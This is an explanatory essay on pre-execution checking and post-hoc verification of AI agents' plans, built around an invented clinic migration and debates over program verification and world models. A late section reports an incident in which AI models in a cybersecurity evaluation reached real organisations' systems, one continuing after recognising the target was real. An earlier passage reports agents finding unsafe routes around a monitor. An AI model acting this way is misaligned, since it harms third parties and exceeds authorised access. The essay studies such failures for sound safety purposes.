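# Checking an AI agent's plans before they run and verifying their consequences afterwards

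## What it means to check a plan, and for a plan to be correct

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, paying bills or steering a machine. In most current agents, a large language model (a program trained to produce text) chooses and orders the actions, and the resulting list is the agent's plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, represents a plan as a finite sequence π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is a call to a software tool, a sub-task for another agent or a physical action. Plans can also have branches, such as "if the numbers differ, stop".

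The agent acts on behalf of a principal, which may be a person or an organisation. Some actions are hard or impossible to undo, so principals often want an evaluator to check a plan before the agent carries it out. The evaluator may be a person, a conventional program or another language model. Because the plan has no effects yet, the evaluator must predict them from a world model, which is a simplified description of the world. It then compares the predicted effects with a specification, which is an explicit statement of what the plan must achieve and avoid. After the agent has acted, the actual effects can be observed.

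Checking a plan before it runs and verifying its effects afterwards raises two questions. Can the first check establish more than a provisional claim that the plan is correct, meaning a claim that is justified for now but may be withdrawn if later evidence contradicts it? And how should the observed effects change that claim? The American philosopher John Dewey held that a practical judgment can be conclusively tested only by acting on it, and some computer scientists have reached similar views from a quite different starting point. The answers depend a good deal on what "correct" means.

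### A clinic changes its appointment system

The following case is invented. A clinic keeps 40,000 appointment records in an old database and has bought a new system. The clinic's manager asks an agent to make the move, and the agent proposes this plan:

1. Copy all 40,000 records to the new system.
2. Compare the number of records in the two systems, and stop if the numbers differ.
3. Switch the clinic's online booking page to the new system.
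4. Wait 24 hours, then delete the old database.

The specification requires that the new system hold every record, that every service that uses the appointments keep working, and that the old database be gone at the end. The world model consists of the two systems and a list of the services that use the old database. The list contains only the booking page.

The manager and a second language model review the plan, find nothing wrong and approve it. The agent carries it out. Both systems hold 40,000 records, the booking page takes bookings, and the deletion succeeds, so every listed check passes. But the old database also fed a service that texts patients a reminder the day before their appointment, and nobody had listed that service. For 24 hours it runs on a database that no longer receives new bookings. Then the agent deletes the database and the reminders stop.

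Step 2 tests a postcondition, a statement that should be true of the world once an action or a whole plan has finished. This postcondition is fairly weak, because a record with the wrong date still counts as a record. But that weakness didn't cause the trouble in this story, since the copying went perfectly.

### Before, during and after

Dantas and colleagues sort verification methods by when they are applied. Pre-execution verification examines the full plan before the agent acts, so the evaluator can reject or revise it before anything irreversible happens. However, it needs the complete plan, and most of the methods in the survey only handle workflows with a finite set of steps fixed in advance. Runtime verification examines each action just before the agent takes it, or at most a few steps ahead. This suits agents that plan as they go, but it cannot cover actions the agent has not yet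 generated. Post-hoc verification examines the complete record after the task has ended, which helps with auditing and with learning for future tasks but comes too late to prevent harm. Of the 38 studies, 15 concern verification before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards; the other 9 are not tied to a particular stage.

A plan needs to be checked as a whole, even if every step is also checked. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. But in most settings fewer than 5 per cent of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues note that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

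A pre-execution check is any examination of a particular plan before its actions take effect. Pre-deployment evaluation is broader and covers any examination of an agent or its plans before real use, including trial runs in a test environment. Outcome verification means comparing what happened after the plan ran with what the specification required or the evaluator predicted. It overlaps with what the survey calls post-hoc verification, but the two are different. An agent's record mostly contains its own actions and its tools' replies. In the clinic example, the record ends with a successful deletion, and the missing text messages do not appear in it. To discover them, somebody would have to ask the patients or notice that patients had not turned up.

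The clinic's plan was checked at all three moments. The manager approved it beforehand, the agent compared the counts while carrying it out, and the record afterwards showed no problems. All three checks missed the reminder service because they used the same list.

### Judging a plan and judging the agent that wrote it

An evaluator can also assess the agent instead of the plan. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith pointed out that we call people reliable rather than correct. Correctness applies to a single action in a particular setting. Reliability, experience and good judgment produce the largest number of correct actions, but they don't guarantee that any one action will be correct. In his view, most software earns acceptance in the same way, by working tolerably well for a long time where people use it, and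 a mathematical proof is "at best added insurance".

Most published tests of AI agents are judgments of this second sort, about the agent rather than a particular plan. On a 2024 safety benchmark of 2,000 test cases that Dantas and colleagues cite, none of 16 popular agents scored above 60 per cent. That result measures how the agents of that year performed overall, not whether any given plan of theirs was sound. Similarly, if the clinic's agent had already moved the records of a thousand other clinics without a complaint, the manager would have good grounds to expect a smooth move, but no grounds to think that anyone had looked for a reminder service in *this* clinic. Conversely, an agent that writes a flawless plan can still write a terrible one later.

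The two judgments inform each other. A run of bad plans is evidence against the agent, and a good record is a reason to expect its next plan to be good. But whether a plan is good and whether an agent is good are separate questions. Judging a plan requires details of the case at hand, whereas judging an agent requires many cases.

### Four senses of "correct"

A plan is *correct in the model* if it meets its specification assuming the world model is accurate. It is *correct in the world* if its actual consequences meet the specification. It *fits the intention* if its actual consequences are what the principal wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down. It is *reasonable on the evidence* if it was a good choice given what the people choosing it could have known at the time.

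The clinic's plan was correct in the model. The booking page was the only service listed there, and step 3 moved it, so every listed service kept working. The plan was not correct in the world, because the patients' reminders stopped. It also did not fit the intention of the manager, who did not want them to stop.

If the specification had required only that the booking page keep working, the same plan would have been correct in the world, because it would have met the whole specification. It would have failed only the intention, since the same patients would still have missed the same appointments.

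| Sense | Specification covers "every service" | Specification covers only the booking page |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the model | Yes | Yes |
| Correct in the world | No | Yes |
| Fits the intention | No | No |
| Reasonable on the evidence | Depends on what a search would have found | Depends on what a search would have found |

So the same oversight can count as a breach of the specification or as a gap in it, depending on the wording. The broad wording is better because someone who later discovers the silent reminder service can cite the line it breaches. But it doesn't help the evaluator much beforehand. Testing "every service" requires a complete list of services, and the oversight happened because the list was incomplete.

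A plan can also fail a check and still be acceptable in practice. If the agent had noticed 300 duplicate records and merged them, the new system would have held 39,700 records. This would have violated the specification, which required all 40,000, but the manager might well have been pleased. Similarly, if the list had included a service that the clinic had switched off years ago, a plan that ignored that service would have failed in the model but done no harm in the world.

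Whether the plan was reasonable on the evidence depends on how easily someone could have discovered that the reminder service relied on the old database. If the database kept a log of every program that connected to it, and the reminder service appeared in that log each evening, a few minutes of reading would have revealed the connection. Approving a permanent deletion without checking the log was then careless. But if an outside company ran the reminders from a nightly copy, under a contract that the previous manager had signed and nobody could find, the approval may have been sensible. The harm to the patients is the same in both cases, so judging the approval only by that harm is an example of what psychologists call outcome bias.

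### Smith's program, model and world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and Khrushchev was in New York. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals back to earth, which the system's designers had not anticipated.

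Smith opens with this false alarm and asks whether it would have helped to prove the warning system's program correct. He thinks not, and he explains why with a diagram that places a model between the program and the world. The model is the world as the program's designers conceived it. A controller for traffic lights, for example, contains a model of how long vehicles take to cross and how much metal they contain. Cyclists wait at such lights in vain because a bicycle has too little iron to trigger the detector under the road. Every model has to leave things out to be useful, but actions take place in the full world, including the parts the model leaves out.

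Proofs of correctness concern the left-hand link. A specification describes the desired behaviour, a program gives the steps for producing it, and the proof shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. But people write both in the terms of the same model, so the proof shows that two descriptions agree with each other. Smith wanted his colleagues to call this "relative consistency" and to stop using the word "correctness". He wrote in 1985 of the link between model and world that "we have no theory of this right-hand side relationship".

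He illustrates the point with a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires that, given a number C, the program produce A and B such that A × B = C. Someone writes the program and proves that it meets the specification. They try it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and C for every number they try. The proof is valid, but they forgot to require that neither factor be 1. After they add that condition, the next version may return −1 and −14, which satisfies the new specification but is just as useless.

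The moonrise and the factoring program are different kinds of failure, although Smith uses both against the same word. In the factoring case the model is right, because arithmetic is as the programmer took it to be, but the specification failed to capture the intention. At Thule the radar's designers wanted the right thing, an alarm if and only if missiles were coming, but their model of what reflects radar signals was too simple. In the terms above, the factoring program is correct in the world but does not fit the intention, while a warning system proven against its designers' model would have been correct in the model but not in the world. The clinic's plan resembles the moonrise case under the broad specification and the factoring program under the narrow one.

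If "correct" means "as intended", it can be unclear whose intention counts. Smith imagines a chain of orders in which the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who has to write a program that reacts to the difference between two volts and four. Contracts between people also leave things out and rely on common sense to fill them in. In another of Smith's examples, a buyer can specify a refrigerator's temperature, wattage, volume and price without ruling out one that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles when the door opens.

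With AI agents there is often an extra step, in which a language model translates the principal's plain-language request into the formal specification. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of such translations into a standard planning notation had the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, even a perfect proof that the plan meets the specification does not show that the plan does what the principal asked.

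Smith also points out that when engineers can't test in the real setting, they run a simulation built from the model, so they test only the left-hand link. A rehearsal of the clinic's move on dummy systems would have succeeded, because dummy systems built from the list would have had no reminder service.

Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, thought that Smith had claimed far too much. He replied that nearly everyone in software engineering already agrees that a proof about a program does not guarantee what its users intend. For him, the interesting question was which systems avoid this problem. A program that performs a purely mathematical calculation avoids it, because its subject is mathematics itself and there is no gap between model and world that could introduce an error. The hardware may still fail, but one can allow for that by proving a slightly weaker statement: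 either the hardware has failed or the result is right.

Ladkin also denied that leaving things out must distort. The remark "my jacket is red" can be true without mentioning the jacket's size or buttons. He also used an argument of Bishop Berkeley's against Smith. If we had access to the world only through models, we could never tell whether a model resembled it. We evidently can tell, at least sometimes, so we must have some access to the world without the model. We may then be able to describe the relevant feature directly in the specification.

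These are good points, and they justify some of the checks at the clinic. "The new system holds 40,000 records" leaves out detail without saying anything false, and one can check it by counting. The points offer less support for checking that "every service goes on working". Each entry on the manager's list was accurate, but the list was harmful because it was incomplete and the specification covered *all* services. A claim about every member of a class can be false because of a member nobody mentioned. The omission would have been harmless only if the clinic had been a closed system, one in which the description already includes everything that can affect the result. Ladkin concedes that for a drug dispenser or a missile-warning system, one may not be able to establish precisely that the system does what its users intend. He attributes this weakness to the requirements rather than to modelling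 as such, but he and Smith agree on which systems have it.

### Jackson's three drugs

Neither of them covers much of the fourth sense, whether a plan was a good choice given what one could know. The standard example of this comes from moral philosophy and was published by Frank Jackson in 1991. Spelman's *Moral Obligation, Evidence, and Belief* (2017) quotes it in full. Jill, a physician, has a patient, John, with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill has no way to tell which is which.

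Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even though she knows that another drug would turn out better. Michael Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* presents several variants of the case. Holly Smith's *The "Prospective View" of Obligation* (2011) tabulates the values he gave the outcomes in one of them: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure, 0 for leaving John ill and −100 for his death. The table below keeps Jackson's letters for the drugs and assumes that A is certain to give partial relief and that B is the complete cure.

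| Option | Expected value on Jill's evidence | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A (partial relief) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug B (in fact the cure) | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 | 50 |
| Drug C (in fact lethal) | 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 | −100 |
| No drug | 0 | 0 |

In this case the sensible decision turns out exactly as expected, even though it is certain in advance to be second best. So an evaluator should not choose between plans by asking which is most likely to turn out best. At the clinic, keeping a copy of the old database for a year would be like choosing drug A. It may well be the right thing to do, although another plan will always look better in hindsight. If nothing else depends on the database, deleting it is better because it saves the cost of storage. If another service does depend on it, the best plan would have moved that service too.

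Jill may later learn from a better-informed colleague that B was the cure, and few would object if she then said, "I should have prescribed drug B." But, as Spelman observes, she would not say that she had violated a moral obligation by prescribing A. He concludes that "should" is ambiguous in a way that "morally obligated" is not, and that obligations are not determined by the facts alone. Similarly, the clinic's manager could say, "We should have kept the old database", to comment on how things turned out without admitting carelessness.

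In another of Zimmerman's variants, one drug is in fact best, Jill believes a second is best, and her evidence favours a third. What a decision-maker believes can therefore differ from what her evidence supports, and "reasonable on the evidence" refers to the evidence. A manager who believed that nothing else used the database, but left a readily available connection log unread, does not pass this test just because the belief was sincere. A lucky outcome does not make a choice reasonable either. In Zimmerman's illustration, Jill throws a cloth over the drugs, picks one blindly and happens to get the best, so she acted unreasonably even though John is cured.

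Philosophers disagree about which of these standards determines what Jill *ought* to do. Zimmerman says that a conscientious doctor wants one answer, and that it is useless to tell her that she objectively ought to do one thing and subjectively another. He thinks she ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value on her evidence. He argues that Jill rightly prescribes A while knowing that it is not the best drug. If she were obliged to prescribe the best one, she would be deliberately doing what she believes to be wrong, which a conscientious person never does.

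Holly Smith shows that this argument would also count against Zimmerman's own standard, maximising expected value. In her example, a doctor named Harry can leave a patient's tremor alone or try one of two treatments. He has no probabilities for any of the outcomes, but a trustworthy colleague has told him that doing nothing does not maximise expected value. The worst possible outcome of doing nothing has a value of −30, compared with −110 and −160 for the treatments. Smith argues that a conscientious doctor in his position would do nothing, while knowing that this is wrong by Zimmerman's standard. By the same reasoning, we should then replace expected value with avoiding the worst case as the one true account of obligation, which she calls "clearly a wild conclusion".

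Evaluators don't need to decide which of these standards is best to assess a plan, as long as they say which one they are using. They are often in Harry's position. The clinic's manager didn't know the probability that some unlisted service depended on the old database, and so could not have calculated the expected value of deleting it. The manager could still have compared the worst possible outcome of deleting the database with that of keeping it.

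## Whether a check before execution can be more than provisional

The clinic's manager approved a plan that looked sound and turned out not to be. Perhaps the manager should simply have looked harder. But there is also an argument that no amount of looking could have settled the matter, for this plan or for any other:

1. Whether a plan is correct depends on its actual consequences.
2. A check made before execution reaches those consequences only through a model of the world.
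3. Nothing in the check guarantees that the model includes everything that will affect the consequences.
4. Therefore the check supports only a provisional claim that the plan is correct.

The argument has two main sources, one in philosophy and one in the earth sciences.

### Dewey's physician and the groundwater models

In "The Logic of Judgments of Practice", first published in 1915 and included in *Essays in Experimental Logic*, Dewey (1916) discusses judgments about what to do, such as "he had better consult a physician". Such a judgment concerns an unfinished situation, and acting on the judgment helps to finish it. Dewey concludes that the choice of ends and means remains "hypothetical until the course of action indicated has been tried".

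Dewey based this on doubt about which facts are relevant, rather than on a general doubt about facts. Observing and calculating can both be hard for an astronomer predicting a comet's return, but Dewey thought the main difficulty was making sure that the observations included everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. An observation may be beyond dispute while its relevance is still a hypothesis. At the clinic, the false hypothesis was that the list of services was complete.

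In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) discussed computer models that governments use to decide, for example, whether a proposed nuclear waste store would be safe. Modellers had begun to call such models "verified". Oreskes and colleagues replied that to verify a statement is to demonstrate its truth, which is possible only in a closed system.

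Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a speaker who says that if it rains tomorrow, they will stay home and work on a paper. It rains, but a visitor finds nobody in and concludes that the statement was false. The visitor later learns that the speaker left the house because their mother had died. The statement accurately reported the speaker's intention, but it was incomplete because it didn't allow for such an event. Groundwater models are incomplete in more technical ways. Modellers never have full measurements of the rock, they average over fine detail, and their instruments rely on assumptions of their own. Oreskes and colleagues add that the same is no doubt true of many economic and artificial intelligence models.

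Oreskes and colleagues argue that observations can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree but never verify it. Suppose someone says they will stay home and work if it rains. Finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining, since they may have decided to work despite good weather. Likewise, a model can match every observation so far and still be wrong.

The two sources therefore agree about judgments made before an action but seem to disagree about what its outcome establishes. Dewey thought that the outcome settles the judgment, while Oreskes and colleagues treat a good outcome as more confirmation. Both can be right because they are talking about different claims. Dewey's judgment recommends one course of action, which is over once someone has taken it. A groundwater model must keep making predictions, and an error too small to notice in the historical records can grow large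 over the much longer life of a waste store.

### Whether the outcome makes a plan correct

The premise that correctness depends on actual consequences is true if "correct" means "correct in the world" or "fits the intention", but not if it means "correct in the model" or "reasonable on the evidence". Jackson's physician, Jill, can know as she writes the prescription that drug A is the reasonable choice, and a rare allergy in her patient would not change that. That judgment would change only if somebody showed that she could have known better at the time, for instance by using a test to distinguish the other two drugs.

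If an evaluator claims only that a plan is reasonable given the evidence, no outcome can refute that claim by itself. This is limited reassurance, because the clinic's patients wanted their reminders, and a reasonable plan can still fail to deliver them.

Dewey wrote that the truth or falsity of practical judgments is "constituted by the issue", meaning the outcome. This is a stronger claim than saying that outcomes test these judgments. A test reveals whether a judgment was true all along, but on Dewey's view the judgment was neither true nor false until the outcome arrived.

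Bertrand Russell thought this was a mistake. In *Histoire de la philosophie occidentale*, Russell (1945) imagines a general whose reconnaissance planes report the enemy's preparations. On the common-sense view, the reports are true if the enemy made those preparations, and they stay true even if the general loses the battle. According to Russell, a follower of Dewey cannot tell what to think of the reports until the battle is over. Nor could he easily say whether he had coffee with his breakfast. He would have to believe first that he did and then that he did not, and compare the consequences of the two beliefs. But any statement about those consequences would have to be tested by its own consequences, and so on without end.

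Russell was mainly criticizing Dewey's later general theory of knowledge. Dewey's 1915 essay extended his account of practical judgments to all judgments of fact only as a hypothesis, and he said that he was not arguing for it. In that essay he could accept that the pilots' reports are true. The claims that they cover the enemy moves that matter, and that the general has chosen the right response, would remain hypothetical.

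Russell's view seems to fit the clinic case better, though. The reminder service was already using the old database when the manager approved the plan, so "Nothing else depends on this database" was false before the deletion exposed the error. An evaluator can often discover an existing fact more easily than by running the plan, for example by reading a log. If outcomes created the truth about plans, there would be nothing to find beforehand. Some facts do depend on carrying out the plan, such as whether patients like the new booking page.

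Welchman (2002), in *Logic and Judgments of Practice*, reads Dewey in a way that makes outcomes less decisive. On her reading, someone who makes a practical judgment claims that the proposed course is possible and that it is rational to think it more desirable than the alternatives in the circumstances. Evaluating the judgment therefore requires knowing what the alternatives were and what beliefs the person brought to the choice, as well as how things turned out. The fact that Jill's blind pick happened to produce a cure does not vindicate it.

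Dewey wrote that verification and truth coincide here "unless there is some serious error in the prior analysis", but he did not elaborate. He may have meant this exception to cover lucky successes like Jill's. If so, even Dewey needed some way to assess the reasoning without waiting for the outcome.

### Where a check can be final

A chess player claims that White can force checkmate in two moves. An evaluator goes through every legal reply by Black and finds a mating move against each one. Nothing later in the game can overturn this result, because the rules define every possible move. The premises about models don't apply, since the evaluator's description of the position leaves out nothing that could affect the result. Oreskes and colleagues accept such cases. They hold that one can verify statements of formal logic and mathematics, because people fix the meanings of the symbols and nothing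 depends on measurement. One can even verify the mathematical components of a groundwater model, though not the model itself.

Parts of an agent's plan can also be checked conclusively before they run. If one step is to put 40,000 names in alphabetical order, a proof that the procedure sorts any list correctly is as final as the chess analysis. But something can still go wrong when the step is carried out, even if the procedure is correct.

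People can also be wrong about whether they have a proof. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) gives examples. In 1879 Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture, that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then obtained the American result by a different method, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

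A valid proof never has to be withdrawn, but someone may have to give up the belief that they have one. Rechecking the proof, or having someone else check it, reduces the chance of an undetected mistake in the reasoning, whereas rechecking the clinic's plan against the same list would never have revealed the reminder service.

An evaluator can also reach a final conclusion by claiming less. Suppose the evaluator proves that the clinic's plan will keep every service working *if* the copy is faithful, the booking page works with the new system, and nothing else uses the old database. Discovering the reminder service refutes the last condition, but the proof remains valid. The evaluator has established A → S, where A stands for all the assumptions together and S for the specification, and later evidence against A does not count against this implication. Ladkin's weakened theorem, that either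 the hardware has failed or the result is right, works in the same way.

A conditional guarantee is useful only if its conditions are specific enough for somebody to check. "The plan will work unless something goes wrong" is a conditional guarantee, but no outcome can refute it. "Nothing else uses the old database" is a borderline case. Somebody can look up what connects to that database, but the condition also covers every service that nobody has thought of.

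### The dispute over program verification

Computer scientists have argued for decades over much the same premises, but about programs rather than plans. Program verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it is supposed to do. Barwise reviewed the dispute in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He quotes Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1969 that one can in principle work out from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

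Richard Dudley, of the mathematics department at MIT, wrote in to complain that the quotation left out the words "in any given environment", which Hoare had used in describing the consequences of executing the program. Most of the dispute depends on what "environment" means. If it means a mathematical object, the system is closed and Hoare was right, but if it means a physical computer, purely deductive reasoning will not reach all the consequences. Barwise agreed that the words were missing and replied that "environment" has both meanings in computer science.

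De Millo and colleagues made an early case against program verification. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of discussing, reworking, generalising and using it. Proofs about programs, they said, are too long and dull for anyone to do this, and so give no reason for confidence. Barwise thought that they had a point but overstated it, since programmers can write programs with later verification in mind, and automated proof checkers might catch faulty proofs. The objection is somewhat weaker now. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, notes that specialised programs carry out the proofs, and regards the claim that mathematical validation is purely social as disproven.

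The philosopher James Fetzer made a different attack in 1988, close to the argument at the start of this section. As Barwise reports it, Fetzer accepted that one can prove things conclusively about an algorithm, which is abstract. But he argued that a program running on a machine is part of a complicated physical system, and that predictions about physical systems are uncertain, like all empirical knowledge. He concluded that verification cannot guarantee a program's performance. Some readers accused the journal's editor of publishing an irresponsible and dangerous article.

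Bevier and two co-authors replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They regarded verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. Dobson and Randell, whom the editor asked to put the dispute in perspective, thought the verifiers had claimed too much for their methods. In their view, a proof shows only that certain kinds of error are impossible, and nobody can ever prove that a program will execute correctly.

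Barwise thought much of this came from a single confusion, in which people mistake a mathematical model for the thing it models. He called it the "Fallacy of Identification". A theorem about the model also holds for the thing if the two fit closely enough, but usually nobody can prove mathematically that they do. This is also true of all applied mathematics, which still works rather well. We may have grounds to trust the fit because we built the thing and understand why it should behave like the model, or because we have seen the model predict its behaviour many times.

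Hähnle replies to Fetzer with a similar distinction, using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on the machine. He argues that Fetzer showed that nobody can formally verify code, but wrongly inferred that nobody can verify programs.

Hähnle gives the example of a short Java procedure that takes a whole number *i* and returns *i* + 1. For mathematical integers, it is trivial to prove that the result is always one more than the input. But Java stores these numbers in 32 bits, which allows values from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. If the input is the largest of these, the result wraps around to −2³¹. The theorem therefore fails for the running code on one of about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

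A verifier can use the wrap-around arithmetic instead, but this makes the proofs much harder, and few people want a program whose correctness relies on 2 × 2³⁰ being −2³¹. Most verification tools therefore offer ordinary integers as an option, although this is strictly speaking incorrect. Which arithmetic is suitable depends on what the program is for, which Hähnle calls its "application context". Once somebody has chosen the context and explained the choice, the proof is as good as any in mathematics, but it cannot show that the choice was right.

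The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since both accept that the proof is about a model and that the machine may depart from it. They disagree about how much this matters, and Hähnle has good reasons to think it matters little. The tools that turn a program into running code introduce very few errors, and computers detect and correct faults in memory and communication. People also designed the machines and the programming languages, so they have the blueprint, which biologists and social scientists don't have for what they study.

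For AI agents' plans, however, this defence misses the relevant gap, which is between the plan and the situation in which it runs. The clinic's computers executed the plan exactly, but nobody has a complete description of a clinic against which to check such a plan. Barwise distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which includes the users and the surroundings and has a job to do in the real world. He wrote that many bugs in programs that reach general use are not programming errors, but arise because nobody anticipated some situation in which the program would have to operate. Modelling users properly, in his view, is so hard that modelling a computer, or the solar system, is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Hähnle likewise observes that many reported software failures turn out to be misunderstandings between people about the application context.

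### Guaranteed safe AI

The same dispute has returned, now about AI systems rather than ordinary programs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The approach combines a mathematical world model, a specification, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

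The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", so the proposal is compatible with the argument that prior checks are provisional. An agent that ran an electricity grid would need a model of the power stations, the weather, the customers and anyone who might attack the grid. Fetzer's objection then becomes the practical problem of how to know that such a model leaves out nothing important.

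Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose the proof establishes that the probability of violating the specification is at most ε if the world model is adequate. Let δ be the probability that the model is inadequate. Then

P(violation) ≤ ε + δ.

If the verifier reduces ε to one in a million, but there is a one in a hundred chance that the model omits something important, the overall bound is just over one in a hundred. Further work on the model might lower that bound, but further work on the proof will barely change it.

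The proposal still has a considerable advantage over asking a second language model whether a plan looks safe, because somebody has to write the world model down. Nobody can read a list of the assumptions a language model relies on when it approves a plan. The clinic had such a list, with one entry, and a receptionist who saw it might have asked about the text messages.

### A test environment that was not closed

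Engineers can try to build a closed system instead of modelling an open one, by running an agent in a sealed test environment where its actions should affect nothing outside. But they are then assuming that the environment is sealed, and this assumption could be wrong like any other.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the assumption was false. Anthropic had been testing its Claude models on exercises in which a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that provided the environment, the machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised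 access to the real systems of three organisations.

The earliest of these incidents dates from April 2026. Anthropic discovered them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The safety of these exercises rested on a conditional guarantee that an attack is harmless if the environment is sealed. The conditional was sound, and one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, worked through it. According to Anthropic, the model observed early in the run that a step it was considering would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, and never revisited that conclusion. An older model recognised that its target was real and carried on,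 whereas a newer one stopped. Anthropic cautions against reading much into the comparison, since these were three separate incidents, not a controlled experiment.

A long series of uneventful tests would not have shown that the environment was sealed either. We would expect uneventful runs if the machines had no internet access, but also if they had access and the model never used it.

Unlike "every service", an engineer can directly test the claim "these machines cannot reach the internet". Two companies relied on that assumption, and neither had tested it properly. Anthropic says that carefully validating all routes to the internet before the evaluations began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The case therefore supports the premise that nothing in a check guarantees a complete model, but not the idea that checking beforehand is futile. This is Anthropic's account of its own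 mistake, and at the time of publication it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

### Which assumptions are untested

One may object that this conclusion is trivial. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that we can never verify any scientific hypothesis. If so, "provisional" describes the claim that aspirin relieves headaches as well as the claim that the clinic's plan is correct. It also describes what people find after a plan has run, since somebody may miscount the records. Because the label fits every claim about the world, it doesn't help a manager decide whether to approve a deletion.

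The objection is right that an evaluator who reports only that a plan is "provisionally correct" tells the reader almost nothing. But the argument also draws attention to the assumptions that connect the model to the world, some of which have been tested much better than others. Oreskes and colleagues stress that confirmation comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of observations. They recommend words such as "good", "fair" and "poor" over "verified", because readers are more likely to ask further questions about a graded rating than an affirmative one.

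The clinic's evaluator could have reported something like this, with the details again invented:

| Assumption | Support before the plan runs | Further test available |
|---|---|---|
| The copying program reproduces every record faithfully | Good: its makers know how it works, and it has copied many other databases | Compare the contents of the records as well as their number |
| The booking page works with the new system | Fair: the supplier says so | Make some trial bookings |
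| Nothing else uses the old database | Poor: nobody has mentioned another use, but nobody has asked | Read the connection log, or disconnect the database for a week before deleting it |

All three assumptions are provisional, but the last has the weakest support, and the permanent deletion also depends on it.

The arithmetic for guaranteed safe AI applies here too. If the plan is certain to succeed when all three assumptions hold, the probability that it fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is false. Suppose the manager guesses 1 per cent for the copying, 2 per cent for the booking page and 15 per cent for some other use of the database. The plan then has at most an 18 per cent chance of failing, and 15 points of that come from the last row. The manager had no such figures, but would probably have picked out the last row even with bad guesses. Disconnecting the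 database for a week would have stopped the reminders while somebody could still reconnect it.

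## What each kind of pre-execution check establishes

The clinic's manager and a second language model read the plan before the agent carried it out. Other checks were possible, such as having a program step through the plan or having the agent rehearse it on a copy of the clinic's systems. Each kind of check relies on something it does not test, so a plan can pass one and still fail because of a problem that another would have caught.

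### Plan validators

A plan validator is a program that works out what each action in a plan would do to a described situation. It needs a description of the starting situation, a goal, and a rule for each action. The rule lists the action's preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects, the changes it makes. Researchers usually write these in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning problems.

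Here is a three-step version of the clinic's plan. At the start, the old database exists and the booking page uses it.

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy the records | The old database exists | The new system holds the records |
| 2. Switch the booking page | The new system holds the records | The booking page uses the new system and not the old database |
| 3. Delete the old database | The new system holds the records, and no service uses the old database | The old database is gone |

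The validator finds that the old database exists, so step 1 can go ahead. It then adds "the new system holds the records" to its description, which meets the precondition of step 2. After step 2, no service in the description uses the old database, so step 3 can go ahead. The resulting description matches the goal, so the validator accepts the plan. If the agent had put the deletion before the switch, the validator would have stopped at the deletion, because the booking page would still have been using the old database.

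The standard validator, VAL, dates from 2004. It reports whether a plan is valid and, if not, identifies the first action whose preconditions fail, according to *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026). *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) says that developers who use language models for planning mostly use VAL to filter out bad plans, trigger repairs or clean up training data. That paper instead uses VAL's verdicts as a reward in training.

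A valid plan is correct in the model, and that result is as final as the chess analysis, but whether the plan works in practice depends on how accurate the description is. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) notes that VAL tests a plan against "ground-truth" files. These files are true by definition in a benchmark, because the researchers invented the problem, but for the clinic, somebody would have to write them and could get them wrong. Classical planning also treats any fact missing from the starting description as false, so it assumes that an unlisted service doesn't exist. If somebody adds the line "the reminder service uses the old database", the validator rejects the same plan at step 3.

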